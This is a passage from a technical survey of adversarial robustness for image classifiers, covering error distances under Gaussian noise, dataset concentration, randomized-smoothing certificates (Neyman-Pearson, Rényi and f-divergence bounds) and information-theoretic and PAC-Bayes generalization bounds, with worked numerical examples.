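With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the distance to the boundary is 0.23. In CIFAR-10's dimension, the noise has a typical length of 5.54, more than 20 times that distance. Moving in a random direction is a very inefficient way to reach the boundary, so if noise of length 5.54 occasionally causes an error, there must be another error much closer.

Neural networks are not linear, but Ford and colleagues found that the distance to the nearest error, estimated with PGD, was close to this prediction for most test images on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so the distance predicted from one label's error rate can be much larger than the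 distance to the nearest error.

For nonlinear classifiers, the isoperimetric inequality bounds the distance to the nearest error from noisy images, not from the clean one. At least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, but the clean image can be much farther away. For example, suppose a classifier errs only on points farther than 5.71 from a clean image. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of the noisy copies are that far away. The typical noisy copy is then only 0.16 from an error, while the clean image is 5.71 from one.

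Ford and colleagues compared five networks with the bound and found that the median distance from noisy images to the nearest error was already close to the largest possible given the error rate under noise. Increasing that distance much further requires almost perfect accuracy under noise. For example, a median distance of 0.5 at σ = 0.1 requires an error rate below 3 in 10 million. Training on noisy images did not come near this accuracy. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of up to σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its training images at that noise level but only 77.5% on test images.

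Testing accuracy under Gaussian noise also helped expose gradient masking. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defenses that later attacks had broken, and none improved accuracy under noise. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 did. But the test can wrongly suggest that a defense has failed, since an adversarially trained MNIST network withstood small perturbations better without becoming more accurate under noise.

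### How concentrated are real images?

Whether clean errors explain the vulnerability of image classifiers depends on how concentrated natural images are. Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated this concentration by searching for error sets that grow as little as possible when expanded. For ℓ∞ budgets, they covered dense clusters of training images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set. They then measured how many separate test images fell in the set before and after expansion.

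Each set they find puts an upper limit on the adversarial risk that concentration alone can guarantee. If a set containing 5% of the images expands to only 18%, concentration alone cannot prove that a classifier with 5% clean error must have an adversarial risk above 18%. A better search could lower this limit but not raise it.

Prescott and colleagues searched half-spaces instead. They looked for directions along which images vary a great deal relative to how far an attacker can push them. On a 784-dimensional normal distribution with an error set of one half and an ℓ∞ budget of 1, their method returned 84.18%, compared with the exact value of 84.13%. The box method found no set there whose expansion left out any of the sample. The half-spaces also grew much less on images:

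| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Minimum error set | After expansion, Mahloujifar and colleagues | After expansion, Prescott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 5% | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 5% | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5% | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% |

The small growth on CIFAR-10 is unsurprising for an ℓ∞ attacker. If one pixel value were normal with a standard deviation of 0.25, an error set containing the brightest 5% of values would grow to 6.4% at a budget of 8/255.

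These measurements are better evidence about the population than the distances between sampled classes are. A half-space chosen on one half of the data can be tested on the other half like any fixed classifier. With 30,000 test images, the measured probability is unlikely to be more than about 0.7 percentage points below the true one.

Actual networks do far worse than concentration requires. Mahloujifar and colleagues compared their estimate with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a clean error of 12.7%. At a budget of 8/255, the network's error under attack was 53.0%, while the box method found a set of slightly more than 12.7% that grew to only 29.2%. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the network's error under attack was 10.7% and the box method's set grew to 8.3%, which made that network look nearly optimal. Prescott and colleagues later found much smaller growth on MNIST, which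 removes the basis for that conclusion.

The ℓ2 results are similar. On CIFAR-10, a set containing 5.1% of the images grew to 5.8% at a perturbation budget of 0.49. On MNIST, at a budget of 1.5, one set grew from 1.1% to 2.1% of the images, while the best network in the comparison had 20% error under attack.

Low concentration does not prove that a robust classifier exists, because these measurements ignore labels. If the true label in the two-Gaussian example were always the sign of the sum, a classifier returning that sign would have no errors at any budget under Mahloujifar and colleagues' definition. An attacker could push many inputs across the boundary, but this would not cause errors because their true labels would change too. The usual definition counts those inputs toward adversarial risk.

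### Adding labels to the measurement

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, identify another problem with ignoring labels. For two Gaussian classes, the error set that grows least is a half-space on the far side of one class, away from the decision boundary. Inputs there are the easiest to classify, and any reasonable classifier should get them right. In the example where the sign of the sum determines the label, this half-space grows from 2.3% to 12% probability at an ℓ2 budget of 1. A strip along the decision boundary, where real errors are more likely, starts with the same probability but grows to 21%.

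Zhang and Evans therefore consider only error sets whose labels are uncertain enough. They score each image by

1 − (share of annotators who chose the assigned label) + (largest share for any other label).

If 70% of annotators call a picture a cat, 30% call it a dog and the dataset labels it a cat, the score is 0.6. Using the human labels in CIFAR-10H, the researchers found an average score below 0.1 over all test images but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the errors of leading robust networks. They then searched for slowly growing error sets with an average score of at least 0.17.

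For a clean error of 8% and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the search gave a robust accuracy of about 82%, compared with about 90% without the label condition. The best network at the time reached 66%. The search shows that concentration and the label condition allow an accuracy of 82%. Zhang and Evans present this figure as the most one can hope for, but the search cannot establish an upper limit, because a better one might find an error set that allows more. Prescott and colleagues had already raised the estimate without the label condition from about 82% to 93.7%, for a clean error of 5%, just by searching half-spaces.

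The label condition also assumes that future classifiers will make certain kinds of errors. It would not cover a classifier whose few errors were on unambiguous images.

Ambiguous images account for only a small part of the measured vulnerability. Zhang and Evans let one adversarially trained network decline to classify the 2% of test images with the most uncertain labels. Its accuracy under attack rose from 59.5% to 60.4%, so it still misclassified nearly 40% of the remaining images, most of which people label consistently.

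## Certificates from random noise and statistical divergences

Divergences between distributions can also prove that no attack will succeed on a given input. The main technique is randomized smoothing, which turns any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g by adding noise to the input:

g(x) = the class c with the highest Pr[ f(x + η) = c ], where η is normal with variance σ² in every coordinate.

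In practice, a computer labels many noisy copies of x with f and counts the votes. The proof uses only those labels, so f can be a network of any size or design. This allowed Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, to certify classifiers on full-resolution ImageNet photographs, which other certificates could not handle at the time. Certified accuracy was 49% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, for a classifier with 67% clean accuracy, and 12% at a budget of 3, for a classifier with 44% clean accuracy.

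### Overlap between noisy inputs

Without noise, an input x and an attacked input x + δ are two separate points. Their total variation distance is 1 and their KL divergence is infinite, so neither measure limits how differently f can treat them. Noise replaces the two points with two overlapping Gaussian distributions. If r is the ℓ2 length of δ, the distances between them are

- total variation: 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1;
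- KL divergence: r²/2σ²;
- Rényi divergence of order α: αr²/2σ².

The Rényi divergence of order α of P from Q is ln( Σ q·(p/q)^α ) / (α − 1). It approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and a larger α gives more weight to outcomes that are much more likely under P than under Q.

By the data-processing inequality, the distributions of labels that f gives to noisy copies of x and of x + δ cannot differ by more than these amounts. This bound holds even if the attacker knows the true label when choosing δ, because it applies to every fixed pair x and x + δ. The attacker may also know f and σ, but must not know the noise used for the prediction. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) state this condition explicitly in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* and draw fresh noise for every query.

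To compare the certificates, suppose that σ is 0.5, there are two classes, and f assigns the top class to 90% of the noisy copies of x. An attacker must lower that share to 50% to change the prediction of g. For each inequality, the certified radius is the largest r at which the inequality rules out such a drop.

### From differential privacy to Rényi divergence

Lecuyer and colleagues introduced smoothing as a provable defense in 2019, with a proof based on differential privacy. Researchers had developed differential privacy to limit how much a published statistic reveals about any one person. Let P(E) be the probability of an event E for noisy copies of x, and Q(E) its probability for noisy copies of x + δ. For every β between 0 and 1,

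Q(E) ≤ e^β · P(E) + γ, where γ = 1.25 · exp(−σ²β²/2r²).

The same inequality holds with P and Q exchanged. One direction limits how far the top class can fall, and the other limits how far the runner-up can rise. If their shares at x are p₁ and p₂, the prediction cannot change while

p₁ > e^(2β) · p₂ + γ(1 + e^β).

With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the best choice is β ≈ 0.94, which gives a radius of 0.20.

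This is less than a third of the radius that the Neyman-Pearson argument below gives. Some of the loss comes from treating the two classes separately. With only two classes, limiting the runner-up to 50% is enough, which raises the radius to 0.27. The rest comes from the formula for γ. At r = 0.64 and β = 0.82, the smallest γ that makes the inequality true for Gaussian noise is 0.27, but the formula gives 1.02, which excludes nothing.

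KL divergence gives a simpler certificate. In this example the divergence is 2r² nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is then at most r, so the top class's probability falls by at most r and stays above one half while r < 0.40. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) uses a slightly sharper form of Pinsker's inequality, which gives 0.41. The exact total variation distance is 2Φ(r) − 1, which reaches 0.4 at r = 0.52.

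Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Gaussian Noise*, ask how large a Rényi divergence an attacker needs to change the most likely class. With two classes, the cheapest change is to a tie, so the attacker must turn shares of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.5 and 0.5. This requires a divergence of

−ln(2M), where M = [ (0.9^(1−α) + 0.1^(1−α)) / 2 ]^(1/(1−α)).

The divergence between the noisy inputs is at most αr²/2σ², so the certificate holds while αr²/2σ² is less than −ln(2M), the divergence required to change the prediction. At α = 2, M is 0.18, the required divergence is 1.02 nats and the radius is 0.505. The radius also approaches 0.505 as α approaches 1. The largest radius is 0.516, at α of about 1.45, where the required divergence is 0.77 nats.

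Cohen and colleagues reprint this formula in their appendix with an outer exponent of 1 − α instead of 1/(1 − α). At α = 2, the reprinted version would give a radius of 0.78, larger than any valid certificate can guarantee from these shares.

### The Neyman-Pearson argument

Cohen and colleagues find the exact answer by constructing the worst possible base classifier. They do this using the Neyman-Pearson lemma from the theory of statistical tests. For two distributions P and Q, you get the most probability under Q for a fixed probability under P by choosing the points where the ratio of Q's density to P's is highest.

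1. For two Gaussians with equal variances, this ratio depends only on a point's position along the direction of the attack, and it rises steadily in that direction.
2. The runner-up label holds 10% of the noisy copies of x. It gains the most from the attack if those copies are the ones farthest along δ. They then fill a half-space that begins 1.28σ = 0.64 from x.
3. After a shift of length r, the half-space contains a share Φ(r/σ − 1.28) of the noisy copies. The share reaches 50% when r = 0.64.

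For any top-class probability p, the attacked share is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), and the certified radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The radius R is tight when only p is known. For any perturbation larger than R, there is a base classifier with the same p at x whose smoothed prediction changes under that perturbation. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires more information about f.

When there are more than two classes, knowing p₂, the share of the second most likely class, can increase the certified radius to (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)). For shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.27, compared with 0.13 if only the 0.6 is known. The algorithm in the paper uses the simpler formula, with 1 − p in place of p₂.

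The table compares the certificates for σ = 0.5 and two classes, with exact probabilities:

| Certificate | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| KL with Pinsker's inequality | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Exact total variation | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Rényi, best order | 0.52 | 0.95 | 1.29 |
| Neyman-Pearson | 0.64 | 1.16 | 1.55 |

At p = 0.9, total variation and Rényi divergence give almost the same radius, but the gap between them widens as p grows. Total variation is the most probability that any event can lose. At r = 0.52, the event that loses the most falls from 70% to 30%. An event that starts at 90% falls no lower than 59%, but the total variation bound does not take this into account. Even at p = 1, its radius cannot exceed 1.35σ, and the radius from Pinsker's inequality cannot exceed σ. The Rényi and Neyman-Pearson radii have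 no upper limit as p approaches 1.

In the two-Gaussian example, the sum classifier is linear, and smoothing a linear classifier leaves its predictions unchanged. At the center of a class, adding noise with σ = 0.5 gives the sum a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5. Hence p = Φ(4) and R = 0.5 × 4 = 2, which equals the distance to the decision boundary. With exact probabilities, the Neyman-Pearson certificate therefore gives a certified accuracy of 84.1% at an ℓ2 budget of 1, equal to the robust accuracy. With the same noise, the total variation certificate cannot certify a radius above 0.67, so its certified accuracy at that budget is zero.

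The formula for R gives the same number as Ford and colleagues' prediction of the distance to the nearest error, −σΦ⁻¹(μ) with μ = 1 − p. That distance is only an estimate for a nonlinear f, but it is guaranteed for the smoothed classifier.

*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) extends the Neyman-Pearson argument beyond Gaussian noise to broad classes of distributions, including discrete ones. Suppose inputs are strings of bits, the noise flips each bit with probability 0.2, and the attacker changes one bit. The total variation distance between the two noisy distributions is 0.6, so a bound based on that distance alone would allow the top class's share of noisy copies to fall from 90% to 30%. The Neyman-Pearson bound is tighter. The runner-up has at most 10% of the original noisy copies. At worst, the noise has flipped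 the attacked bit in all of these copies, which makes them four times as likely after the attack. The runner-up's share therefore reaches at most 40%, so the attack cannot change the prediction.

### One framework for many divergences

An f-divergence is the average under Q of k(p/q), where k is a convex function with k(1) = 0. Setting k(t) = t·ln t gives the KL divergence, and setting k(t) = |t − 1|/2 gives total variation. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, by Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), builds certificates from any f-divergence and allows any type of noise.

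The method considers every distribution within a given divergence of the noisy copies of x and finds the one that most reduces the top class's lead. If the top class still leads under that distribution, no attack within the budget can change the prediction. The problem is convex, so a computer can solve it efficiently. *CRFL* (2021) applies the same framework to protect models that many parties train together from backdoors planted by some of those parties. It adds noise to the model's weights instead of its inputs. The paper's appendix notes that Dvijotham and colleagues call this kind of certificate "information-limited".

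The set of distributions within a given divergence contains every shifted Gaussian that an attacker can produce, along with many distributions that no attacker can produce. *CRFL* writes the two sets as equal, which is not true in general. The certificate remains valid because protection against the larger set includes protection against the smaller one, but the radius is usually too small.

Pinsker's inequality gives a radius of 0.40, but solving the problem exactly for KL divergence gives a larger one. A tie at 0.5 and 0.5 has a KL divergence of 0.511 nats from 0.9 and 0.1, which gives a radius of 0.505. In the opposite direction, the divergence is 0.368 nats and the radius is 0.43. Both radii are valid because the KL divergence between two Gaussians with equal variances is the same in both directions, so one can use the larger.

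The privacy certificate belongs to the same family. With k(t) = max(t − e^β, 0), the f-divergence is the smallest γ for which the privacy inequality holds. With this exact γ and the best β, the certified radius is 0.64, the same as from the Neyman-Pearson argument. In two-class problems, the privacy inequality with the exact γ is therefore as strong as any other.

### What a certificate rules out for FGSM and Carlini-Wagner

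A certificate covers every change shorter than R, so neither FGSM nor the Carlini-Wagner attack can alter the prediction of g within that radius. The proof does not use gradients, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker averages gradients over many noisy copies, and gradient masking cannot inflate the result.

FGSM's budget is usually given in ℓ∞ and must be converted to ℓ2 for comparison with the certified radius. Changing every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image by ε gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 55.4ε. A certified radius of 0.64 therefore rules out a successful FGSM attack for budgets below about 2.9/255. At the common budget of 8/255, the length is 1.74, which exceeds the radius, so the certificate doesn't show whether FGSM succeeds.

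If a Carlini-Wagner attack on the smoothed classifier g finds an adversarial example at a distance below R from a certified input x, either the code has an error or the certificate is false. An attack on the base classifier f can succeed much closer to x. In 3,072 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 28, so almost no noisy copy falls near x, and f could be wrong throughout a small region around x without changing the vote that determines g's output.

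An attack doesn't always succeed just outside the certified radius R. Cohen and colleagues ran an attack similar to PGD against a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. The attack found adversarial examples within 1.5R for 17% of the certified images and within 2R for 53%. Against a linear classifier, it would have found one just beyond R every time.

The true p of a neural network is unknown, so the algorithm replaces it with a lower confidence bound estimated from random samples. If the network assigns 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies to the top class, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.897, and the radius shrinks from 0.641 to 0.632. Because of sampling error, the algorithm can issue a false certificate, with probability at most 0.1% for each input.

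An attacker can also make the predictor abstain inside the radius without changing the majority class. At r = 0.6 in the worked example, the top class may hold only 53% of the votes, and a predictor that takes 100 noisy copies and requires 99.9% confidence would almost always abstain. Cohen and colleagues mention this weakness and suggest certifying a margin instead. Requiring the top class to keep at least 60% of the votes reduces the radius from 0.64 to 0.51.

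Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the guarantee for each input with an average one. They approve inputs with a test that takes little compute, and tune it on a sample of unlabeled data so that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs are both approved and successfully attacked. The test also runs on noisy inputs, so the smoothing bound applies. An attack of size r can raise an error rate on noisy inputs from q to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ). With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, the rate without an attack must be at most 2.7% to stay below 5% under attack. The average guarantee is not a certificate in the sense used here, because any particular approved input may still be vulnerable.

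### The entropy bound for a single noisy prediction

A classifier can also add noise once and return that one label, without taking a vote. Its predictions are then random, and its adversarial risk is the average probability of an error after the worst permitted change. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, bound how much an attack can raise this risk. Let m(x) be the distribution of labels at x and H(m(x)) its entropy. If no permitted change produces a KL divergence of more than ε between label distributions, then

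adversarial risk − clean risk ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · E[ e^(−H(m(x))) ],

where E denotes an average over inputs. The 2021 paper repeats the proof, which has four steps:

1. Draw one label from m(x) and another, independently, from m(x + δ). The second can be wrong while the first is right only if the two labels differ, so the increase in error is at most the probability that they differ.
2. That probability is 1 − Σ mᵢ(x)·mᵢ(x + δ), where the sum runs over the classes.
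3. By Jensen's inequality, the sum is at least exp( Σ mᵢ(x)·ln mᵢ(x + δ) ).
4. The exponent equals −KL − H(m(x)), and the KL divergence is at most ε.

Suppose every input has a 90% chance of the right label and a 10% chance of the wrong one. The entropy is 0.325 nats and e^(−H) is 0.722. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 1 − 0.905 × 0.722 = 0.346, or about 35 percentage points.

At ε = 0, the attacked and clean label distributions are identical, so the true increase in error is zero, but the bound is 27.8 points. Most of this comes from the first step, because two independent draws from the same distribution differ 18% of the time. Jensen's inequality raises the 18% to 27.8%. The gap is largest for a classifier that guesses uniformly among ten classes. No attack can increase its error, but the entropy bound allows an increase of 90 points.

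A better proof draws the two labels together instead of independently. Total variation distance is the smallest probability of disagreement that any joint way of drawing them can achieve, and it is zero when the distributions are identical. Pinot and colleagues use this in their 2021 paper to prove that

adversarial risk ≤ clean risk + (largest total variation distance).

They also prove a multiplicative bound. If the Rényi divergence of order α between label distributions is at most ε, then

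adversarial risk ≤ (e^ε · clean risk)^((α−1)/α).

With σ = 0.5, a KL divergence of 0.1 nats between noisy inputs corresponds to an ℓ2 budget of 0.224. The bounds on the increase in error then compare as follows, starting from a clean error of 10%:

| Bound | Largest possible increase in error |
|---|---|
| Entropy | 34.6 points |
| Total variation | 17.7 points |
| Rényi, best order | 13.6 points |
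| Neyman-Pearson | 10.2 points |

The entropy bound is tighter than the total variation bound when predictions are nearly certain, which in the two-class example means the top class has a probability above about 98%. If the entropy is zero, the bound is 1 − e^(−ε), or 9.5 points at ε = 0.1, which is the most that a KL divergence of 0.1 allows.

Pinot and colleagues tested noisy networks on CIFAR-10 with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. Their attacks took an average across 80 noise draws at each step. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 lowered clean accuracy from 95.8% to 82.4%, but raised accuracy under a 60-step Carlini-Wagner attack from 3.4% to 52.3%. Under 20-step PGD, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 58.7%. The 38.4% is for an undefended network, whose accuracy stronger attacks usually reduce to almost zero, so the PGD figures probably overstate robustness. Pinot and colleagues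 also expect that averaging over many more draws would lower their results.

The proven figures are lower. The 2021 paper reports a guaranteed accuracy of 45% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on the same pixel scale, or 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that budget, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a total variation distance of 0.38. Subtracting this from the 82% clean accuracy leaves 44%, close to the reported 45%.

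The noise can also be added after an inner layer, in which case r becomes the largest distance that the attacker can move that layer's output. The data-processing inequality ensures that the later layers cannot weaken the guarantee. If the earlier layers at most double the length of any change to the input, noise with σ = 0.5 and a 90% vote certifies a radius of 0.32 at the input instead of 0.64.

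### More information about the base classifier

The half-space in the Neyman-Pearson argument is a pessimistic assumption about f, and further measurements can rule it out. In *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues also measure how fast the top-class probability changes as x moves. They estimate this gradient from the same kind of data, the labels f gives to noisy copies of x.

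In the worked example, the gradient's length is at most 0.35, and only a half-space reaches this maximum. If the measured gradient were zero, the runner-up's region could not lie only on one side of x. The worst case would then be a region on both sides of x along the direction of the attack, starting 1.64σ = 0.82 from x, with 5% of the noisy copies on each side. The attacker would have to move almost 0.82 to reach a tie, so the certified radius would rise from 0.64 to 0.82. If the gradient has its maximum length, as it does for a linear classifier, measuring it does not increase the certified radius against an attack in the worst direction.

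On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the improvement was small for general ℓ2 attacks but larger for ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute changes, and for ℓ2 attacks on a single color channel. The certified region is also no longer a ball, because the gradient shows which directions are more dangerous.

Mohapatra and colleagues prove that knowing every derivative of the class probabilities at x exactly would determine those probabilities everywhere, because Gaussian smoothing makes the probabilities equal to their Taylor series. The certificate would then cover all changes to x that keep the top class's probability above 50%. In practice, even the first derivative needed specially designed estimators, because simple ones required far too many samples.

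A certificate can also use the network's confidence scores, which usually lie between 0 and 1 for each class, by bounding a class's average score over noisy copies. If the average is 0.9, it could be that 90% of the copies score 1 and the rest score 0, in which case a shift of 0.64 could lower the average to 0.5. Alternatively, every copy might score exactly 0.9. Copies with any other score would then have zero probability around x, and therefore around x + δ, so no attack could change the average. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* uses the distribution of scores to distinguish such cases, and obtains better guarantees on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than a method that uses only the average.

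### Noise restricted to feasible inputs

Some systems discard noisy copies that are invalid inputs or that the classifier is not confident about, and count votes only among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that putting the vote share among the remaining copies into the usual formula can produce false certificates.

Suppose a filter discards nine out of ten noisy copies and the classifier assigns the top class to 90% of the rest. The smoothing proof concerns the probability that a copy is both retained and given the label, which is 0.09 for the top class and 0.01 for the other. With σ = 0.5, using these joint probabilities in the two-class formula gives a valid radius of 0.25. The usual formula, applied to the 90% figure, gives a radius of 0.64, which the proof does not justify.

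The false radius can be far too large. Suppose inputs lie on a line, f labels them by sign, and the filter keeps only noisy copies farther than 1.5 from zero. At x = −0.167, about 90% of the retained copies are negative, so the usual formula again gives 0.64. But the prediction changes at zero, 0.167 away, and the joint probabilities give exactly that radius. If the filter instead kept only copies farther than 5 from zero, a 90% vote would occur about 0.054 from the change. Khilji and colleagues prove that with an arbitrary filter, the surviving vote shares and σ alone cannot guarantee any positive radius. They also verified that labels change inside false radii for a released confidence filter from a method called AuditVotes.

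This problem does not arise if the filter keeps exactly the noisy copies that fall in a convex set, which is a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The set of images with all pixel values between 0 and 1 is an example. With such a filter, the usual formula is valid for the surviving votes, so a 90% share certifies a radius of 0.64.

Knowledge of the feasible set can also increase the radius. Khilji and colleagues prove that if the variance of the retained noise is at most Λσ² in every direction and for every center, the Rényi radius grows by a factor of 1/√Λ. With σ = 0.5 and pixel values limited to the range from 0 to 1, the variance of a retained pixel is largest, at 0.29σ², when the original pixel is 0.5. For a 90% share of the surviving votes, the Rényi radius therefore rises from 0.52 to 0.96, well above 0.64. But restricting the noise also pulls bright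 and dark pixels toward middle gray, which reduces the contrast available to f and makes a 90% share harder to reach.

The variance condition can hold even for non-convex sets. In one of their examples, σ is 1 and the filter keeps points in two separate horizontal bands, each with a different label. The prediction changes at a distance of 0.1 from the chosen input. The joint probabilities certify a radius of 0.041, and a certificate based on KL divergence and the variance bound certifies 0.095. The usual formula gives 0.119, which is wrong because it exceeds 0.1. The researchers used a similar two-band filter, along a direction learned from training images, on CIFAR-10.2, a newer set of images in the same ten classes. The Rényi certificate covered more images than the joint probabilities did and needed no additional runs of the network.

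## Bounds that carry robustness from training data to new data

A network can withstand attacks on its training images and still fail on new ones, as Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network did. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) tracks this gap during adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ budgets from 2/255 to 8/255. Error on attacked training images keeps falling, but after a certain point error on attacked test images starts to rise. This effect, known as robust overfitting, is worse at larger budgets.

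The generalization gap is the average loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data. In *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025) derive an upper bound on this gap for convex losses when several computers train together. The bound grows with the perturbation budget and the number of training steps. The gap on CIFAR-10 follows the same pattern, although neural networks do not have convex losses. Information theory offers bounds that do not need convexity.

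### Information stored in the weights

Let S be a training set of m examples and W the weights that a learning algorithm produces from it. For losses between 0 and 1, Xu and Raginsky proved in 2017 that

|average generalization gap| ≤ √( I(W; S) / 2m ).

The average is over training sets and any randomness in the algorithm. If W were independent of S, the training examples would be no different from new ones and the average gap would be zero. I(W; S) is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of W and S and the distribution they would have if they were independent, so when it is small, the average gap must be small too. It differs from the mutual information between an input and its representation, which Zhu and colleagues used.

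The bound is infinite for many deterministic algorithms, because continuous weights can encode the whole training set. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) notes that this makes ordinary stochastic gradient descent hard to handle, since its only randomness may come from the initial weights and the order of the data. The paper adds noise to the weights in its proof and lets the noise's shape depend on earlier training steps.

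A tighter version replaces the right side with the average over examples of √( I(Zᵢ; W) / 2 ), where I(Zᵢ; W) is the information W contains about the single example Zᵢ. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) applies this version to data augmentation.

The two-Gaussian example shows the difference. Suppose a learner sets W to the average of y·x over the training set and classifies by the sign of W·x. I(W; S) is infinite, but for each example

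I(Zᵢ; W) = (d/2) · ln( m/(m − 1) ) ≈ d/2m,

where d is the number of coordinates. With 100 coordinates and 50,000 examples this is 0.001 nats, so the average gap is at most 2.2 percentage points. The same figure holds under attack at any budget, because the proof requires only a loss between 0 and 1. The error of a linear classifier under the worst permitted change is such a loss, and it is easy to compute.

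However, if d grows in proportion to m, each example contributes about half a nat, and the bound stays at 50 points no matter how large the training set is. Yueksel (2026) proves in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* that choosing a better learner cannot always avoid this problem. The setup draws examples in pairs and trains on one of each pair, chosen by a coin flip. The information measure is how much the difference between the pair's two losses reveals about the coin flip.

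For a class of linear predictors with losses such as the logistic loss, every learner that is accurate at the optimal sample size reveals a constant fraction of a bit per pair on some distribution, when the dimension is at least proportional to the number of examples m. Bounds that scale this information by the range of the loss then stay above a positive constant, while the true gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The theorem covers the case without an attacker, which is equivalent to an attack budget of zero, so a method meant to work at every budget has the same problem.

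One response is to reduce the information. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) interprets gradient noise, dropout and data augmentation as ways to do so. *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2023) adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.01 to the weights during adversarial training, and reports higher accuracy on clean images and under PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack. These accuracies were measured under particular attacks, so they don't show that the information bound is small.

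### The PAC-Bayes bound at two values of the KL divergence

A PAC-Bayes bound concerns a distribution over models. Before seeing the data, the researcher fixes a distribution P over models, called the prior. Training then produces another distribution Q, called the posterior, and the classifier draws a model from Q for each prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, every Q satisfies

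risk on new data ≤ risk on training data + √( [ KL(Q‖P) + ln((m + 1)/δ) ] / 2m ).

A sharper form limits the KL divergence between two coin flips, one with the training risk as its probability and the other with the true risk, to twice the expression under the square root. For 50,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a training risk of 5%, the two forms give:

| KL(Q‖P) in nats | Added term | Bound, simple form | Bound, sharper form |
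|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.1 points | 15.1% | 10.6% |
| 100,000 | 100.0 points | 105.0% (vacuous) | 90.1% |

The 90.1% is not strictly vacuous, but guessing among ten equally likely classes would be wrong only 90% of the time.

Suppose P is a Gaussian centered on the initial weights and Q is a Gaussian centered on the trained weights, both with the same standard deviation in every weight. The KL divergence is then the squared distance between the centers divided by twice the variance. For a network with a million weights, it is about 1,000 nats if training moves a typical weight by 4.5% of the standard deviation, and about 100,000 nats if it moves a typical weight by 45%. More noise in the weights lowers the divergence but usually raises the training risk. Without noise, Q is a single network and its divergence from P is infinite.

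*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) showed that this compromise can work when there is no attacker. Choosing Q to minimize the bound gave non-vacuous values for stochastic networks with millions of weights. Older bounds based on counting parameters are already vacuous on MNIST for a network with 72 units in its first layer.

*Convergence of Statistical Estimators via Mutual Information Bounds* (2024) cites a proof by Catoni that with the best possible prior, the KL term in a PAC-Bayes bound becomes the mutual information between the sample and the parameters. That prior is the average of Q over all possible training sets, which nobody knows in practice. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) explains that the mutual-information bound holds on average over training sets,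 while the PAC-Bayes bound holds with high probability for the training set at hand.

### The loss under attack

To account for an attacker, we replace the error at x with the largest error at any x′ within the attacker's budget. This new loss is still 0 or 1, so both bounds keep their form. However, *Computing non-vacuous PAC-Bayes generalization bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions* observes that the bounds often become vacuous because attacks raise the training risk.

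Computing that training risk is the harder problem. It has a closed form for a linear model with squared error, where an attacker with ℓ2 budget ε can raise the loss to at most (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖)². *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) uses such closed forms to derive PAC-Bayes bounds, and its experimental results are consistent with them.

For a neural network, researchers usually substitute the error under one attack for the true maximum error. The bound then limits the error under the same attack on new data, but the error under a stronger attack can exceed it.

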